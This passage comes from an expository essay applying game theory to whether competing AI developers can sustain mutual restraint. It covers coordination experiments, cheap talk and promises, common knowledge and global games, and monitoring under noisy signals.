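Going up one step costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents if everyone else is at least that high, so it pays on average when the chance of that is above one half. This threshold is lower than in the running example, but someone with 15 partners who choose independently has to be about 95% sure that each one will go at least that high.

The experimenters announced the minimum after every round. Crawford reports that 31% of people in the large groups started at 7 and only 2% at 1, but that their choices moved towards 1 over ten rounds. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) say in *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments, that several other teams have since replicated this with groups of six to fourteen.

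Van Huyck and his colleagues also tried a version in which extra effort cost nothing, and groups quickly reached the best outcome. When they restored the cost, effort collapsed again. A shared history of success wasn't enough to sustain high effort in these large groups, which is a reason to doubt that precedent alone would sustain restraint among many developers.

Pairs did much better than large groups. People who kept the same partner coordinated on the best outcome, while people who drew a new partner each round showed little or no trend in either direction. The few leading AI developers, who meet repeatedly, probably fall between the fixed pairs and the large groups.

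The same researchers ran another game in which each of nine players earned most by matching the group's median effort. Crawford compares the first game to a faculty meeting that can't begin until every member has arrived, and this one to a meeting that needs only half. Groups in the median game stayed at the first round's median, which was usually inefficient but not the worst possible outcome. Using the median seems to have kept a few pessimists from lowering the whole group's result.

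Devetag and Ortmann warn that the penalties for missing the target also differed between the two games, so the quorum may not explain the whole difference. They describe a later experiment in which van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin varied both quorum and group size. In the first round, people responded more strongly to the quorum than to group size.

Building a group slowly can also help. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination* notes that uncertainty about what others will do can be enough to make people choose less than 7, even though everyone would earn the most if all chose 7. Devetag and Ortmann report that Weber found a small group that coordinates well can keep doing so as it adds members, provided that it grows slowly and the newcomers know its history. This suggests that two or three developers might begin an agreement and admit others later. But a developer outside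 the agreement can race from the first day, while people waiting to join one of Weber's groups had no way to hurt it.

#### How well belief thresholds predict choices

Further experiments test whether people show less restraint when the belief threshold is high. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants. They then ran a new one with students at Brown University, who played sixteen different stag hunts at once in each of fifteen rounds, with a new partner every round. The researchers ranked the games by what they call the basin of attraction of the cooperative choice. This is how likely the other player can be to choose the safe option before cooperating stops being the best choice. It equals one minus the belief threshold, or 1/3 in the running example.

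These are five of the sixteen games, from a version in which the participants played for ordinary cash:

| Belief threshold | Chose to cooperate in round 1 | In round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.55 | 56% | 36% |
| 0.67 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

At first, people's behavior differed less between games than the thresholds would suggest, but the differences grew with experience. In the game with the same threshold as the running example, cooperation fell from 44% to 10%. That is roughly what one would expect if people start out unsure, see some partners choose the safe option, and become more cautious.

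However, the threshold was far from a perfect guide to cooperation. In one game with a threshold of 0.8, half the participants were still cooperating in the last round. In the game with a threshold of 0.43, where cooperation is risk-dominant, cooperation rose above 90% in one group but fell below 20% in another. In the pooled earlier experiments, cooperation by the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90% in games with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9.

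Cooperation also depended on what other games people were playing. In a game with a threshold of 0.62, cooperation had fallen from 47% to 20% when people played it as one of sixteen. Dal Bó and colleagues had new groups play it alone, and cooperation rose with experience to high levels. The researchers suspected that sixteen games were too much to think about, but when they made the single game more complicated by adding three choices, people behaved much as before.

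An earlier experiment by Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio gives more reason for hope. Groups of eight played 75 stag hunts, with different payoffs each time and scrambled labels, so they couldn't just repeat an earlier choice. In the last ten rounds, people took the cooperative option about 90% of the time even when the safe option was risk-dominant. They seem to have learned a general rule of aiming for the outcome that was best for both players. Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it.

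That conclusion is too optimistic for AI developers. The survey lists many arrangements that help people coordinate, but an industry may not have them. It also predates the new experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, in which most people came to make the safe choice in most of the games where it was risk-dominant. A belief threshold of 2/3 makes restraint difficult but not impossible, and two groups facing the same payoffs can reach opposite outcomes.

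### Aumann's objection to promises

Developers can talk to one another, which van Huyck's participants could not. Much of what they say is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by saying it, it binds nobody, and the listener can't check it when it is said. Some of the pledges that AI companies made in 2026 are close to this. If such a pledge could raise A's estimate of B's restraint from 0.5 to 0.7, that would be enough for restraint in the running example, without verification.

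In 1990 Robert Aumann argued that it can't, in a game where joint cooperation pays 9 each, joint safety 7 each, and a mismatch 8 to the player who chose safety and 0 to the other. Applied to B's promise to restrain, his argument goes like this:

1. B's words cost it nothing, so it will say whatever is most likely to get A to do what B wants.
2. B wants A to restrain, whatever B itself is going to do.
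3. A is more likely to restrain if it believes that B will.
4. So B will promise restraint if it means to restrain, and will also promise restraint if it means to race.
5. A promise that B would make in either case tells A nothing about which case it is in, so A's estimate should stay where it was.

Whether the condition in the second step holds depends on the payoffs, and it holds in the running example. A's restraint raises B's payoff from 0 to 4 if B restrains, and from 2 to 3 if B races. The condition also holds in the examples with an explicit risk of disaster, since a developer that races always does better if its rival restrains. In most plausible versions of AI competition, a racer would like its rivals to slow down, so Aumann's objection is serious here.

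The last two steps are more open to question, because they assume that B is just as likely to promise restraint when it plans to race as when it plans to restrain. If A starts out 60% sure that B plans to restrain, and B would make the promise either way, A stays at 60% and races. But if a B that planned to race would make the promise only half the time, out of scruple or fear of embarrassment, hearing it should raise A's estimate to 75%, and A should restrain. Any rate of false promises below three-quarters would be enough. If A started at 30%, however, the rate would have to be below about one-fifth. Even moderately honest talk can therefore help developers who are already near the threshold, but developers who deeply distrust one another need much more honesty.

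### Why a promise might work anyway

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a statement of intent. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker's best choice, once it thinks the listener believes the statement, is to do what it said. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has neither property. In Aumann's game, such a promise is self-committing but, for the reason he gave, not self-signaling. If B promises restraint and thinks A believes it, B expects A to restrain, and B then gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing.

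Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still "do a good deal" to help the two players coordinate. They concede that it is always an equilibrium for everyone to ignore what anyone says, but they object that people don't behave that way. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

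In an earlier paper, from 1988, Farrell suggested that the force of Aumann's argument depends largely on when the speaker decides. The argument is compelling if B has already chosen to race or restrain and then thinks about what to say. If B speaks first and chooses afterwards, what it expects A to believe will affect what it does. B then has a good reason to keep a promise that both parties expect to work, but no such reason to keep one that neither takes seriously. The payoffs don't determine which kind of promise it will be.

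#### Experiments with promises

Russell Cooper and three co-authors tested the effect of talk in a stag hunt in 1992. Joint cooperation earned each player 1,000 points, a lone cooperator got 0, and the safe choice earned 800 whatever the other player did. Charness reports that in the last eleven rounds both players cooperated 0% of the time without messages, 53% with a message from one player and 90% with messages from both. Talk clearly worked, but a player who chose safety gained nothing by luring the other into cooperating. The payoffs therefore don't meet Aumann's condition, and the results are only weak evidence about his objection.

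Clark, Kay and Sefton changed the payoffs to meet that condition. Each player earned 700 if both chose the safe option, and a player who chose it while the other cooperated earned 900. Players announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not send messages. When both players in a pair had announced cooperation, they followed through only half the time, compared with 96% in the same researchers' rerun of the Cooper game. Under the new payoffs, cooperating was the better choice only if the other player would cooperate more than 7/8 of the time, so a player who trusted these announcements would on average have earned less than by choosing the safe option.

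Charness obtained very different results. In sessions in Barcelona, 252 people, mostly students, played ten rounds in anonymous pairs that were randomly redrawn each round. In one treatment, one member of each pair filled in a slip beginning "I intend to play", and then both made their choices. One version of the game paid each player 90 pesetas if both cooperated and 70 if both played safe. If their choices differed, the player who chose safety received 80 and the one who cooperated received 50. Subtracting 50 from these amounts and dividing by 10 gives the payoffs of the running example.

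Without slips, people in that version cooperated 40% of the time, and both players cooperated in 21% of pairs. With slips, 112 of 120 senders promised to cooperate, 107 of them kept the promise, and both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. Raising the threshold to 0.86 or 0.88 barely changed the results. Charness then used Clark and colleagues' payoffs with one-way slips, and both players again cooperated in 84% of pairs, so the payoffs don't explain why promises had worked so poorly in the earlier experiment. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that people may take handwriting more seriously than text on a screen, or that the two groups expected different things of each other. Developers all talk at once, so in this respect they are more like Clark and colleagues' players.

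Two further treatments show when promises stop working. In a prisoner's dilemma, 71 of 90 senders promised to cooperate and only 7 of those 71 did, so a written promise did not by itself bind people who stood to gain by breaking it. The other treatment used the game with a threshold of 0.86, but senders had to choose before writing their slips, and receivers knew this. Senders still promised cooperation 82% of the time but had chosen it in only 57% of those cases, and both players cooperated in 38% of all pairs. Of the six groups, two cooperated almost throughout, two quickly settled on the safe choice, and two were still mixed at the end. The difference from the treatment where the slip came first fits Farrell's suggestion about timing.

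Devetag and Ortmann list Charness's experiment as evidence for Aumann's conjecture. That is fair for the sessions in which senders chose before sending their message, but Charness concluded from the sessions in which the message came first that the data reject the conjecture.

AI developers are probably more like the senders who had already chosen than those who hadn't. By the time a chief executive promises restraint, the company may have ordered the chips, hired the staff and begun the training run. A promise about something nobody has planned yet, such as how to respond if a future model reaches some dangerous capability, is more like those made in the sessions where promises worked.

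All the players in these experiments also knew one another's payoffs. A developer can't be sure that its rival prefers joint restraint to racing alone, and a rival that doesn't would treat its promise as the players in the prisoner's dilemma did. Suppose A's trust in B is 0.7, and B would behave like Charness's senders in the running example if it is willing and like the senders in the prisoner's dilemma if it isn't. After B promises restraint, A should put the chance that B will keep to it at about 0.73, which is enough. With trust of 0.6, the chance would be about 0.65, which is just too low. Students playing for about ten dollars are weak evidence of how large companies behave, but the calculation illustrates how talk can remove most of the doubt about what a willing rival will choose while leaving nearly all the doubt about whether the rival is willing.

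#### Promises with something at stake

Farrell and Rabin discuss a business case much like an agreement among AI developers, in which one of two competing firms tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." This is self-committing if the firms expect to deal with each other for a long time, but it isn't self-signaling, because each firm would want the other to cut back even if it didn't intend to do so itself. Still, they note that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and that experiments generally support the suspicion behind the law that such talk works. Antitrust law may therefore be an obstacle for developers who want to use talk to slow down together.

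They also mention that the offer becomes self-signaling if a firm that breaks the agreement ends up worse off than if the two had never cooperated. In the running example, a B that plans to race gets 3 if its promise persuades A to restrain, and 2 if it says nothing and A races. If breaking a promise lowered B's payoff by more than 1, through lost customers, staff or reputation, B would do better to stay silent than to lie, so A could believe its promise. But the promise would no longer be cheap talk, and B would suffer these losses only if A found out about the broken promise.

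People can also signal their expectations by spending money first. In a 1993 experiment that Crawford describes, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil auctioned nine places in the median game among eighteen people before every round. In all eight groups, bids rose so high that winners could recover the price only if everybody chose the best outcome, and within three to five rounds everybody did. All six groups that played without the auction had settled on a worse outcome. The price was public, so each winner could see that the others had also paid an amount that made sense only if they expected to cooperate.

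## Common knowledge and how small doubts spread

In van Huyck's auction, every winner knew the price and knew that the other winners had seen it. If the experimenters had told each winner the price in private, each would have known it but had to guess whether the others did too. Such guesses can determine whether restraint survives among developers, even when they all want it.

Even when A and B both have the payoffs of the running example, A should race if it suspects strongly enough that B expects racing. A could remove this doubt by learning what B expects, but B might not know that A had learned it, and so might suspect that A still had the doubt.

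Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two developers who hear an announcement in the same room come close to having common knowledge of it. Hardly any facts about AI competition meet that standard, so it matters how far short of it developers can fall and still sustain restraint.

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced the usual measure, common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if each person gives it a probability of at least p, each is at least that confident that all the others do too, and the same holds at every further level. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains that it is enough to find what it calls a p-evident event, rather than check infinitely many levels. A p-evident event is one that everyone believes with probability at least p whenever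 it happens. If such an event also makes everyone believe with probability at least p that the danger is high, then the high danger is common p-belief.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how far a long exchange of messages can fall short of common knowledge. His electronic mail game has two players whose computers confirm each other's messages automatically. A version with developers works like this:

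1. The danger from the next AI system is either low or high, with equal probability. If it is low, a lone racer gets 5, so racing is better whatever the rival does. If it is high, the payoffs are those of the running example, and a developer needs to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival to restrain.
2. Only A learns which it is. If the danger is high, A's computer sends B a message.
3. B's computer confirms the message, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one in ten chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

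If B hears nothing, the danger is probably low. There is only a 1 in 11 chance that the danger is high and the first message got lost, so B races.

Suppose A knows the danger is high but has received no confirmation. Either its message got lost, with probability 0.1, or the message arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Given that no confirmation came, there is a 53% chance that A's message got lost, in which case B has heard nothing and races. The chance that B holds back is therefore at most 47%, so A races too.

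If B received the first message but nothing after it, B is in the same position. It thinks there is a 53% chance that A is still waiting for a confirmation and will race, so B races. The same reasoning applies to every later message. However many messages arrive, both developers race, even though both know the danger is high and would prefer joint restraint.

More reliable messages don't help. If only one in a hundred gets lost, there is a 90% chance that the first ten will all arrive, but whoever is waiting for the next one always puts the chance that its own last message arrived at just below one half.

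The developers would do better with fewer messages. If the computers sent no confirmations, A would be 90% sure that its single message had arrived. That is enough for A to show restraint, and B could do the same whenever it received the message. Endless confirmations undermine restraint because they give each developer a reason to worry about which message failed.

In Rubinstein's arrangement, for any p above one half, it is never common p-belief that the danger is high, and restraint here requires a p of two-thirds. Morris and Shin state the general result that if an equilibrium is p-dominant, and it is common p-belief that the payoffs make it so, then the parties have an equilibrium in which they play it. Developers therefore don't need full common knowledge, but no fixed number of levels of belief is enough, however confident they are at each level.

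*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a version of the game in which a mediator, instead of the computers, informs both players symmetrically. The players can then coordinate as long as messages fail rarely enough. With the payoffs above, suppose a mediator writes to both developers when the danger is high, and each letter independently has a one in ten chance of getting lost. A developer that receives its letter is 90% sure that the other has one too, so it restrains. Both restrain 81% of the time when the danger is high. The arrangement would work for any failure rate below one in three.

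Rubinstein's result doesn't depend much on its unusual setup of automatic replies. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic timing of messages, and to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. A series of bilateral meetings between laboratories may therefore leave doubts that a single meeting of all the laboratories would remove.

### Private estimates of the danger

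Developers are more likely to disagree slightly about evidence than to miss each other's messages. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied games in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error, which they called global games. They proved that when there are two players with two choices each, the players have to make the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink towards zero.

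Morris and Shin illustrate this with two investors. Each gets θ if both invest, θ − 1 from investing alone and 0 from staying out. If both know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria. If each sees θ with a small error, the only equilibrium is for each to invest when their own reading is above 1/2, which is also the value of θ above which investing is risk-dominant.

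The same reasoning applies to the disaster example, where d is the probability that racing causes a disaster. Suppose each developer privately estimates d, acts on its own estimate, and has no reason to think the other's estimate is higher rather than lower. A developer whose estimate is below 0.4 does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A developer that estimates exactly 0.4 thinks there is an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower and that the rival will therefore race. It can be at most 50% sure that the rival will hold back, but it would need to be certain of this to hold back itself. So it races, and so does a developer with a slightly higher estimate.

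Each developer can work this out about the other, which moves the cutoff up again. Wherever the cutoff has got to, a developer right at the cutoff can be at most 50% sure of its rival. The cutoff keeps rising as long as restraint needs more confidence than that:

| Estimate of d at the cutoff | Confidence needed for restraint | Highest confidence possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
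| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The two are equal at d = 4/7, or about 0.57, so doubt also rules out restraint between 0.4 and 4/7. Below 0.4, restraint was never an equilibrium.

The errors can be tiny. Suppose no estimate is off by more than 0.01, all errors in that range are equally likely, and both developers estimate the danger at 0.5. Each knows that the danger is at least 0.49, a level at which joint restraint would be an equilibrium if both knew the true figure. Each also knows that the other's estimate is at least 0.48, and that the other knows the first developer's estimate is at least 0.46. After five such steps the bound falls to 0.4, where racing is as good as restraint even against a rival certain to restrain. The elimination itself raises the cutoff below which a developer races from 0.4 to 0.413, then to 0.425, and past 0.5 on the fifteenth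 step.

No chief executive reasons through fifteen steps, but Morris and Shin point out that a simple rule leads to the same choices. Each player takes its own estimate at face value, treats every possible number of cooperating rivals as equally likely, and then makes the best choice on that basis. A cautious manager with no idea what competitors will do might well decide that way.

Group size also matters under this rule. Suppose there are five developers, the two-firm payoffs still apply, and a single racer spoils restraint for everyone. A developer at the cutoff is equally likely to hold any rank among the five, from most to least worried. All four rivals are above the cutoff only if it is the least worried, so it can be at most 20% sure that they will all restrain. Doubt then rules out restraint until d reaches 0.77. If restraint still works with one racer, the threshold is about 0.63.

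#### Why universal racing survives

In the standard result, Morris and Shin assume that each choice is dominant at one extreme. An investor with a very low reading stays out whatever the other does, and one with a very high reading invests whatever the other does. Eliminating choices from both extremes inward leaves a single cutoff, and so a single equilibrium.

The disaster example has only one such end, because joining a race always beats being left behind. A developer that expects racing will race however dangerous it is, so no elimination can start from the top. Above 4/7, the developers can have an equilibrium in which both restrain, but both racing is also an equilibrium.

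This would change if even one developer were known to stop at some very high danger whatever its rivals did. Suppose everyone knows that A will restrain if it estimates d above 0.9. If B's estimate is just under 0.9, B thinks there is roughly an even chance that A will restrain, and at that level of danger a 7% chance is enough for B to restrain too. A can then restrain at a slightly lower estimate, and the same reasoning repeats at lower and lower estimates down to 4/7. A credible commitment to stop at an extreme danger that may never arise could therefore make restraint the only equilibrium at much lower levels of danger. But A would have to intend to keep the commitment, even though in this example keeping it would leave A worse off if B raced anyway.

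### A rival who might always race

Doubt can also start with the rival's character. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Each would almost certainly like it best if neither armed, and would arm only if it thought the other would. But there is a small chance that a player prefers to arm whatever the other does. Under certain conditions, the only equilibrium is an arms race with probability one. Baliga and Sjöström called this a multiplier effect in the 2001 version of the paper.

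The effect depends on how much reassurance the more peaceful types need. Suppose each developer might be any of five types and knows only its own:

| Chance that a developer is this type | Confidence in its rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 5% | races regardless |
| 10% | more than 95% |
| 15% | more than 85% |
| 20% | more than 70% |
| 50% | more than 50% |

If 5% of developers always race, nobody can be more than 95% sure that a rival will show restraint. The 10% who need more certainty than that will also race, which lowers the limit to 85%. The next 15% then race, which lowers it to 70%, and the next 20% lower it to 50%. The remaining half need more certainty than that, so they race too, even though 95% of developers would show restraint if they were sure their rivals would.

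If the most nervous 10% needed only 90% confidence, the chain would stop at once, and restraint by 95% of developers would be an equilibrium. A small chance of a committed racer is harmless in some industries but ruinous in others, and an outsider can't tell which from the size of the chance alone.

Baliga and Sjöström then let the players exchange cheap talk before choosing. If the chance that a player always arms is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which the probability of an arms race is close to zero.

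Talk could help in the example if the nervous 10% admitted to being nervous. A developer that didn't admit it would then restrain with a probability of 85/90, or 94%, which is enough for all the less nervous types to restrain too, so the chain would lose its second link. But a nervous developer also does better when its rival restrains, so it has a motive to pass as a calmer one, which is Aumann's objection again. Talk can work only if something outweighs that motive, and even then there is another equilibrium in which everybody ignores the talk and arms.

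According to Morris and Shin, two players can report their private information truthfully and reach the best outcome if a player who stays out doesn't gain from the other's investment. If that player does gain, each would like to persuade the other to invest, and full honesty is no longer an equilibrium. A racer in the disaster example gains from its rival's restraint, so developers who compared risk estimates would each have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

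### Fear of being attacked

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, distinguish predatory attackers, who want to take something from a peaceful opponent, from preemptive attackers, who fear that the opponent is about to strike. In their model, weapons always help to keep the peace when both sides have the same information, but if their information differs slightly, more weapons can make peace either easier or harder to sustain.

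The running example shows why. Whether joint restraint is an equilibrium at all depends only on the predatory motive, which is the comparison between 4 for joint restraint and 3 for racing alone. How much doubt restraint can survive depends on the preemptive motive too, because a developer caught restraining gets 0 instead of 2. Suppose both sides acquire something that lowers the payoff from racing alone to 2 but makes being caught worse:

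- If the developer caught restraining gets −1, the belief threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.60, and restraint is easier.
- If it gets −3, the threshold rises to 0.71, and restraint is harder even though racing alone has become less attractive.

A large stock of idle computing power might work this way for AI developers. A paused developer could use it to catch up with a rival that cheats, which lowers the reward for cheating. But the developer could also use it to cheat quickly, which makes the rival more afraid to pause.

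Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that unequal military strength can make peace easier when the two sides have different information. A plausible reason is that the weaker side gains little by attacking and the stronger side has little to fear. They also find that the prospect of peacekeepers may give both sides better incentives. The nearest equivalent for developers is protecting a firm that holds back while others race. In the disaster example, if that firm gets 3 instead of 1 when no disaster occurs, racing is still dominant when the chance of disaster is below 0.4, but the chance up to which doubt rules out restraint falls from 0.57 to 0.5.

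### The form of the doubt

These results rest on particular assumptions about what people are unsure of, so a critic can reasonably ask whether another kind of small doubt would have favoured restraint. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) gives the most general answer. A choice is rationalizable if a player could make it while reasoning consistently about other players who do the same. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that if a player has several rationalizable choices, a suitable slight change in beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable choice. Only predictions that hold for all rationalizable strategies survive every such change, and in a coordination game there are very few of them.

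In the global-game argument, racing at d = 0.5 follows from one plausible kind of doubt, so the argument doesn't prove that racing is the natural outcome there. If developers instead suspected each other of being secretly willing to stop whatever the consequences, a similar chain of reasoning could lead to restraint.

Penta (2013) replies that the theorem needs a very rich set of possible doubts, in which players take almost nothing about one another's payoffs for granted, and that this test is often too demanding. The disaster example supports this reply. If everyone takes it for granted that no developer gains by holding back alone, then universal racing is always an equilibrium. No small doubt about d can then make restraint the only rationalizable choice, so doubt can only work against restraint. Anyone who expects doubt to help restraint has to explain why a developer might hold back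 alone.

The theorem applies to players who choose once, but developers make a series of decisions and watch one another in between. *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) gives the conditions under which a similar result holds when players move over time.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that in a wide class of such games with more players or more choices, a single outcome still survives as the errors shrink toward zero, but which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the errors. Morris and Shin report that the outcome doesn't depend on those details when players have identical payoffs and only two choices, such as restraint and racing.

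### What public information changes

Private errors undermine restraint so severely partly because the developers have only their private estimates of d to rely on. If a trusted body announced that d was 0.5, and both developers believed it and saw each other hear it, they would again be in a game with known payoffs, where joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. The announcement would therefore make restraint possible again but would not guarantee it.

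Morris and Shin work out how precise public information must be to have this effect. They give their investors a public forecast of θ as well as private readings. When the private readings are precise enough compared with the forecast, there is still only one equilibrium. Otherwise, several equilibria can return. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the private readings must be about 0.034 or less to keep the equilibrium unique. If the forecast's standard deviation falls to 0.05, the limit for the private readings falls to about 0.009. Private information has to improve much faster than public information to keep the equilibrium unique, so even a fairly rough public assessment can matter.

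A public signal also affects choices more than its accuracy alone would justify, because each player can use it to help predict what the others will do. Morris and Shin cite a study by Michael Chwe, who found that companies pay more per viewer to advertise to very large audiences when buyers care what other buyers choose. Computer and beer advertisers, unlike battery advertisers, therefore have a reason to pay a premium for the Super Bowl.

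A public report can also weaken restraint. Suppose the report puts d at 0.45, while a developer's own, much better evidence puts it at 0.6. The developer may hardly revise its estimate, but it will suspect that its rival's estimate is a little lower than its own. Near the cutoff, that suspicion may be enough to make the developer race. A regulator that publishes a falsely reassuring assessment could therefore undo restraint even among developers who privately know the assessment is wrong.

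### Global games in the laboratory

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) tested these ideas with a game modelled on speculative attacks against a currency, in which attacking pays only if enough people join. In some sessions everyone saw the same figure for the state of the economy, and in others each person privately saw their own figure, which contained some error.

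People in both kinds of session used cutoffs, as the theory predicts. With private information, the cutoffs were fairly close to the global-game solution. With common information, they moved away from it towards the outcome that paid the group more. But the differences were small, and behaviour was about equally predictable in both cases, although one might expect public information to make it less predictable because the game then has several equilibria. For developers, this suggests that a shared assessment of the danger would help restraint somewhat, but less than the sharp contrast in the theory implies.

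Behaviour close to the theory's predictions doesn't show that people reason through the chain of doubts. When all players have the same payoffs, the global-game solution leads to the same choices as the simple rule of treating every number of cooperating rivals as equally likely, so experiments with such games can't show which one people follow. In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) therefore gave players different payoffs, so that the two would lead to different choices. The simple rule predicted individual choices better. It may be the more useful guide to AI developers, whose payoffs also differ. A developer unsure of its rivals may race because it sees no better than even odds that they will hold back, without reasoning in detail about what they think.

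## Acting on noisy signals of a rival's conduct

A developer that trusts its rival enough to hold back can still lose that trust after bad news. Suppose A, in the running example, assigns a probability of 0.95 to B restraining and assumes that B will keep doing whatever it is doing now. A pays an analyst to watch B's chip purchases and hiring. In any month, the analyst raises an alarm with probability 0.1 if B is restraining and 0.8 if B is racing.

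Among 1,000 hypothetical rivals like B, 950 are restraining and 50 are racing. Alarms go off for 95 of the restraining rivals and 40 of the racing ones, so 95 of the 135 alarms are false. After hearing one alarm, A should put the chance of B's restraint at 0.70. That is still above the belief threshold of 2/3, so A holds back. A second, independent alarm lowers the chance to 0.23, and A races. If the second alarm is only a newspaper repeating the analyst's claim, A should stay at 0.70.

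| A's starting belief in B's restraint | After one alarm | After two alarms | After one alarm and one quiet month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

Lowering A's starting belief that its rival is restraining itself from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the chance that the rival is racing, and a single alarm is then enough to end A's restraint. A has to start above 0.94 to hold back after one alarm and above 0.99 to hold back after two. Even a rival that restrains itself all year has a 72% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

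### When both sides hear false alarms

B probably has an analyst too, and A can't tell whether B has just heard a false alarm about A. How A should respond to an alarm therefore depends on how A thinks B would respond to one.

Suppose each developer starts with a 0.95 estimate that the other is restraining itself, and A then hears one alarm. If B ignores single alarms, A's estimate stays at 0.70 and A can hold back. But if B races after a single alarm, there is a 10% chance that even a restraining B has just heard one and is about to race. A's estimate that B will restrain itself next month then falls to 0.63, and A should race. The same reasoning applies to B, so each developer does best to ignore a single alarm if the other would ignore one, and to race after it if the other would race. The developers therefore have to coordinate on how much bad evidence to tolerate, as well as on restraint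 itself.

If two innocent developers settle on a rule of racing after any alarm, their joint restraint lasts about five months on average before a false alarm ends it. If they instead settle on waiting for alarms in two successive months, it lasts about 56 months. But under the second rule they take longer to catch a real racer, about 2.8 months on average instead of 1.25. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how much damage a racer can do in the meantime.

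### Punishing when nobody has cheated

In the running example, A reacts to an alarm only because the alarm changes what A believes. If A and B were certain of each other's payoffs and each expected the other to hold back, they could ignore every alarm, since neither gains by racing alone. Monitoring helps them by keeping their beliefs aligned.

In a prisoner's dilemma, monitoring has to deter racing. Suppose a developer's payoff is 3 when both restrain and 5 when it races alone. If its rival ignored every bad signal, the developer would gain by racing every month. Repetition can sustain restraint only if racing today makes the rival less likely to restrain later. Each developer therefore has to react to bad signals even when it believes the other has restrained.

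Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked this out for a cartel. Several firms agree to hold back output so that the price stays high. No firm can see what the others produce. They all see the market price, but the price also moves with demand, which nobody observes directly. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price:

1. While the price stays at or above the trigger, every firm produces its restricted share.
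2. When the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price in that time.
3. When those periods are over, everyone returns to the restricted share.

A firm that secretly overproduces earns more now but makes a low price more likely, and a low price sets off a price war that cuts profits. In equilibrium, the extra profit from slightly higher output exactly balances the extra risk, so no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work this out and therefore knows that a low price only means demand was weak, but they still respond with a price war. Green and Porter explain that if firms overlooked low prices because no one had ever cheated, cheating would become profitable in the good periods and the restraint would disappear. No firm gains by holding back its output alone during a price war, because competitive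 output is its best choice when the others are competing.

The same rule works for two developers in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both can hear an alarm that goes off with probability 0.1 if both restrain and 0.8 if either races. After an alarm, both race for one month and then go back to restraint. They race in one month out of eleven on average, so each averages 3.82 a month instead of 4. A developer that raced secretly would gain 1 and raise the chance of an alarm by 0.7. An alarm leads to a month at 2 instead of the usual 3.82, so if the developer cares about next month as much as this one, its expected loss from cheating is 1.27, which is more than the gain.

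If the probability of a false alarm rose to 0.4, each spell of racing would have to last three months, and the average payoff would drop to 2.91. Above a probability of about 0.53, no spell of joint racing would be long enough to deter violations.

In Green and Porter's model, price wars are part of how a working cartel keeps going. They drew the lesson that regulators, who had tended to see price wars as proof that a cartel was falling apart, could be misreading them. They thought American rail freight in the 1880s was a real case, and the estimates for that industry correspond roughly to one ten-week price war a year. By the same reasoning, a brief burst of racing after an alarming event wouldn't show that an understanding among AI developers had failed. It wouldn't show that the understanding still held either, since developers without one would also race.

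The right response to an alarm therefore depends on the game. In the coordination game, A should keep restraining itself if B is probably innocent, but in the prisoner's dilemma, A has to respond as planned even if it is sure that B is innocent. No single response is right for a developer that isn't sure which game it is in, or which game its rival thinks it is in.

### What a shared signal has to reveal

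Both developers in the last example hear the same alarm and know that the other hears it, so the alarm is a public signal. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved the main result about such signals in 1994. It is a folk theorem, the usual name for a proof that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold them down to. For restraint under noisy public signals, the theorem needs two things from the signal:

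- If any one party deviates, the pattern of signals has to change, so that a deviation leaves some statistical trace.
- A deviation by one party has to leave a different pattern from a deviation by another, so that the parties can tell, on average, who was responsible.

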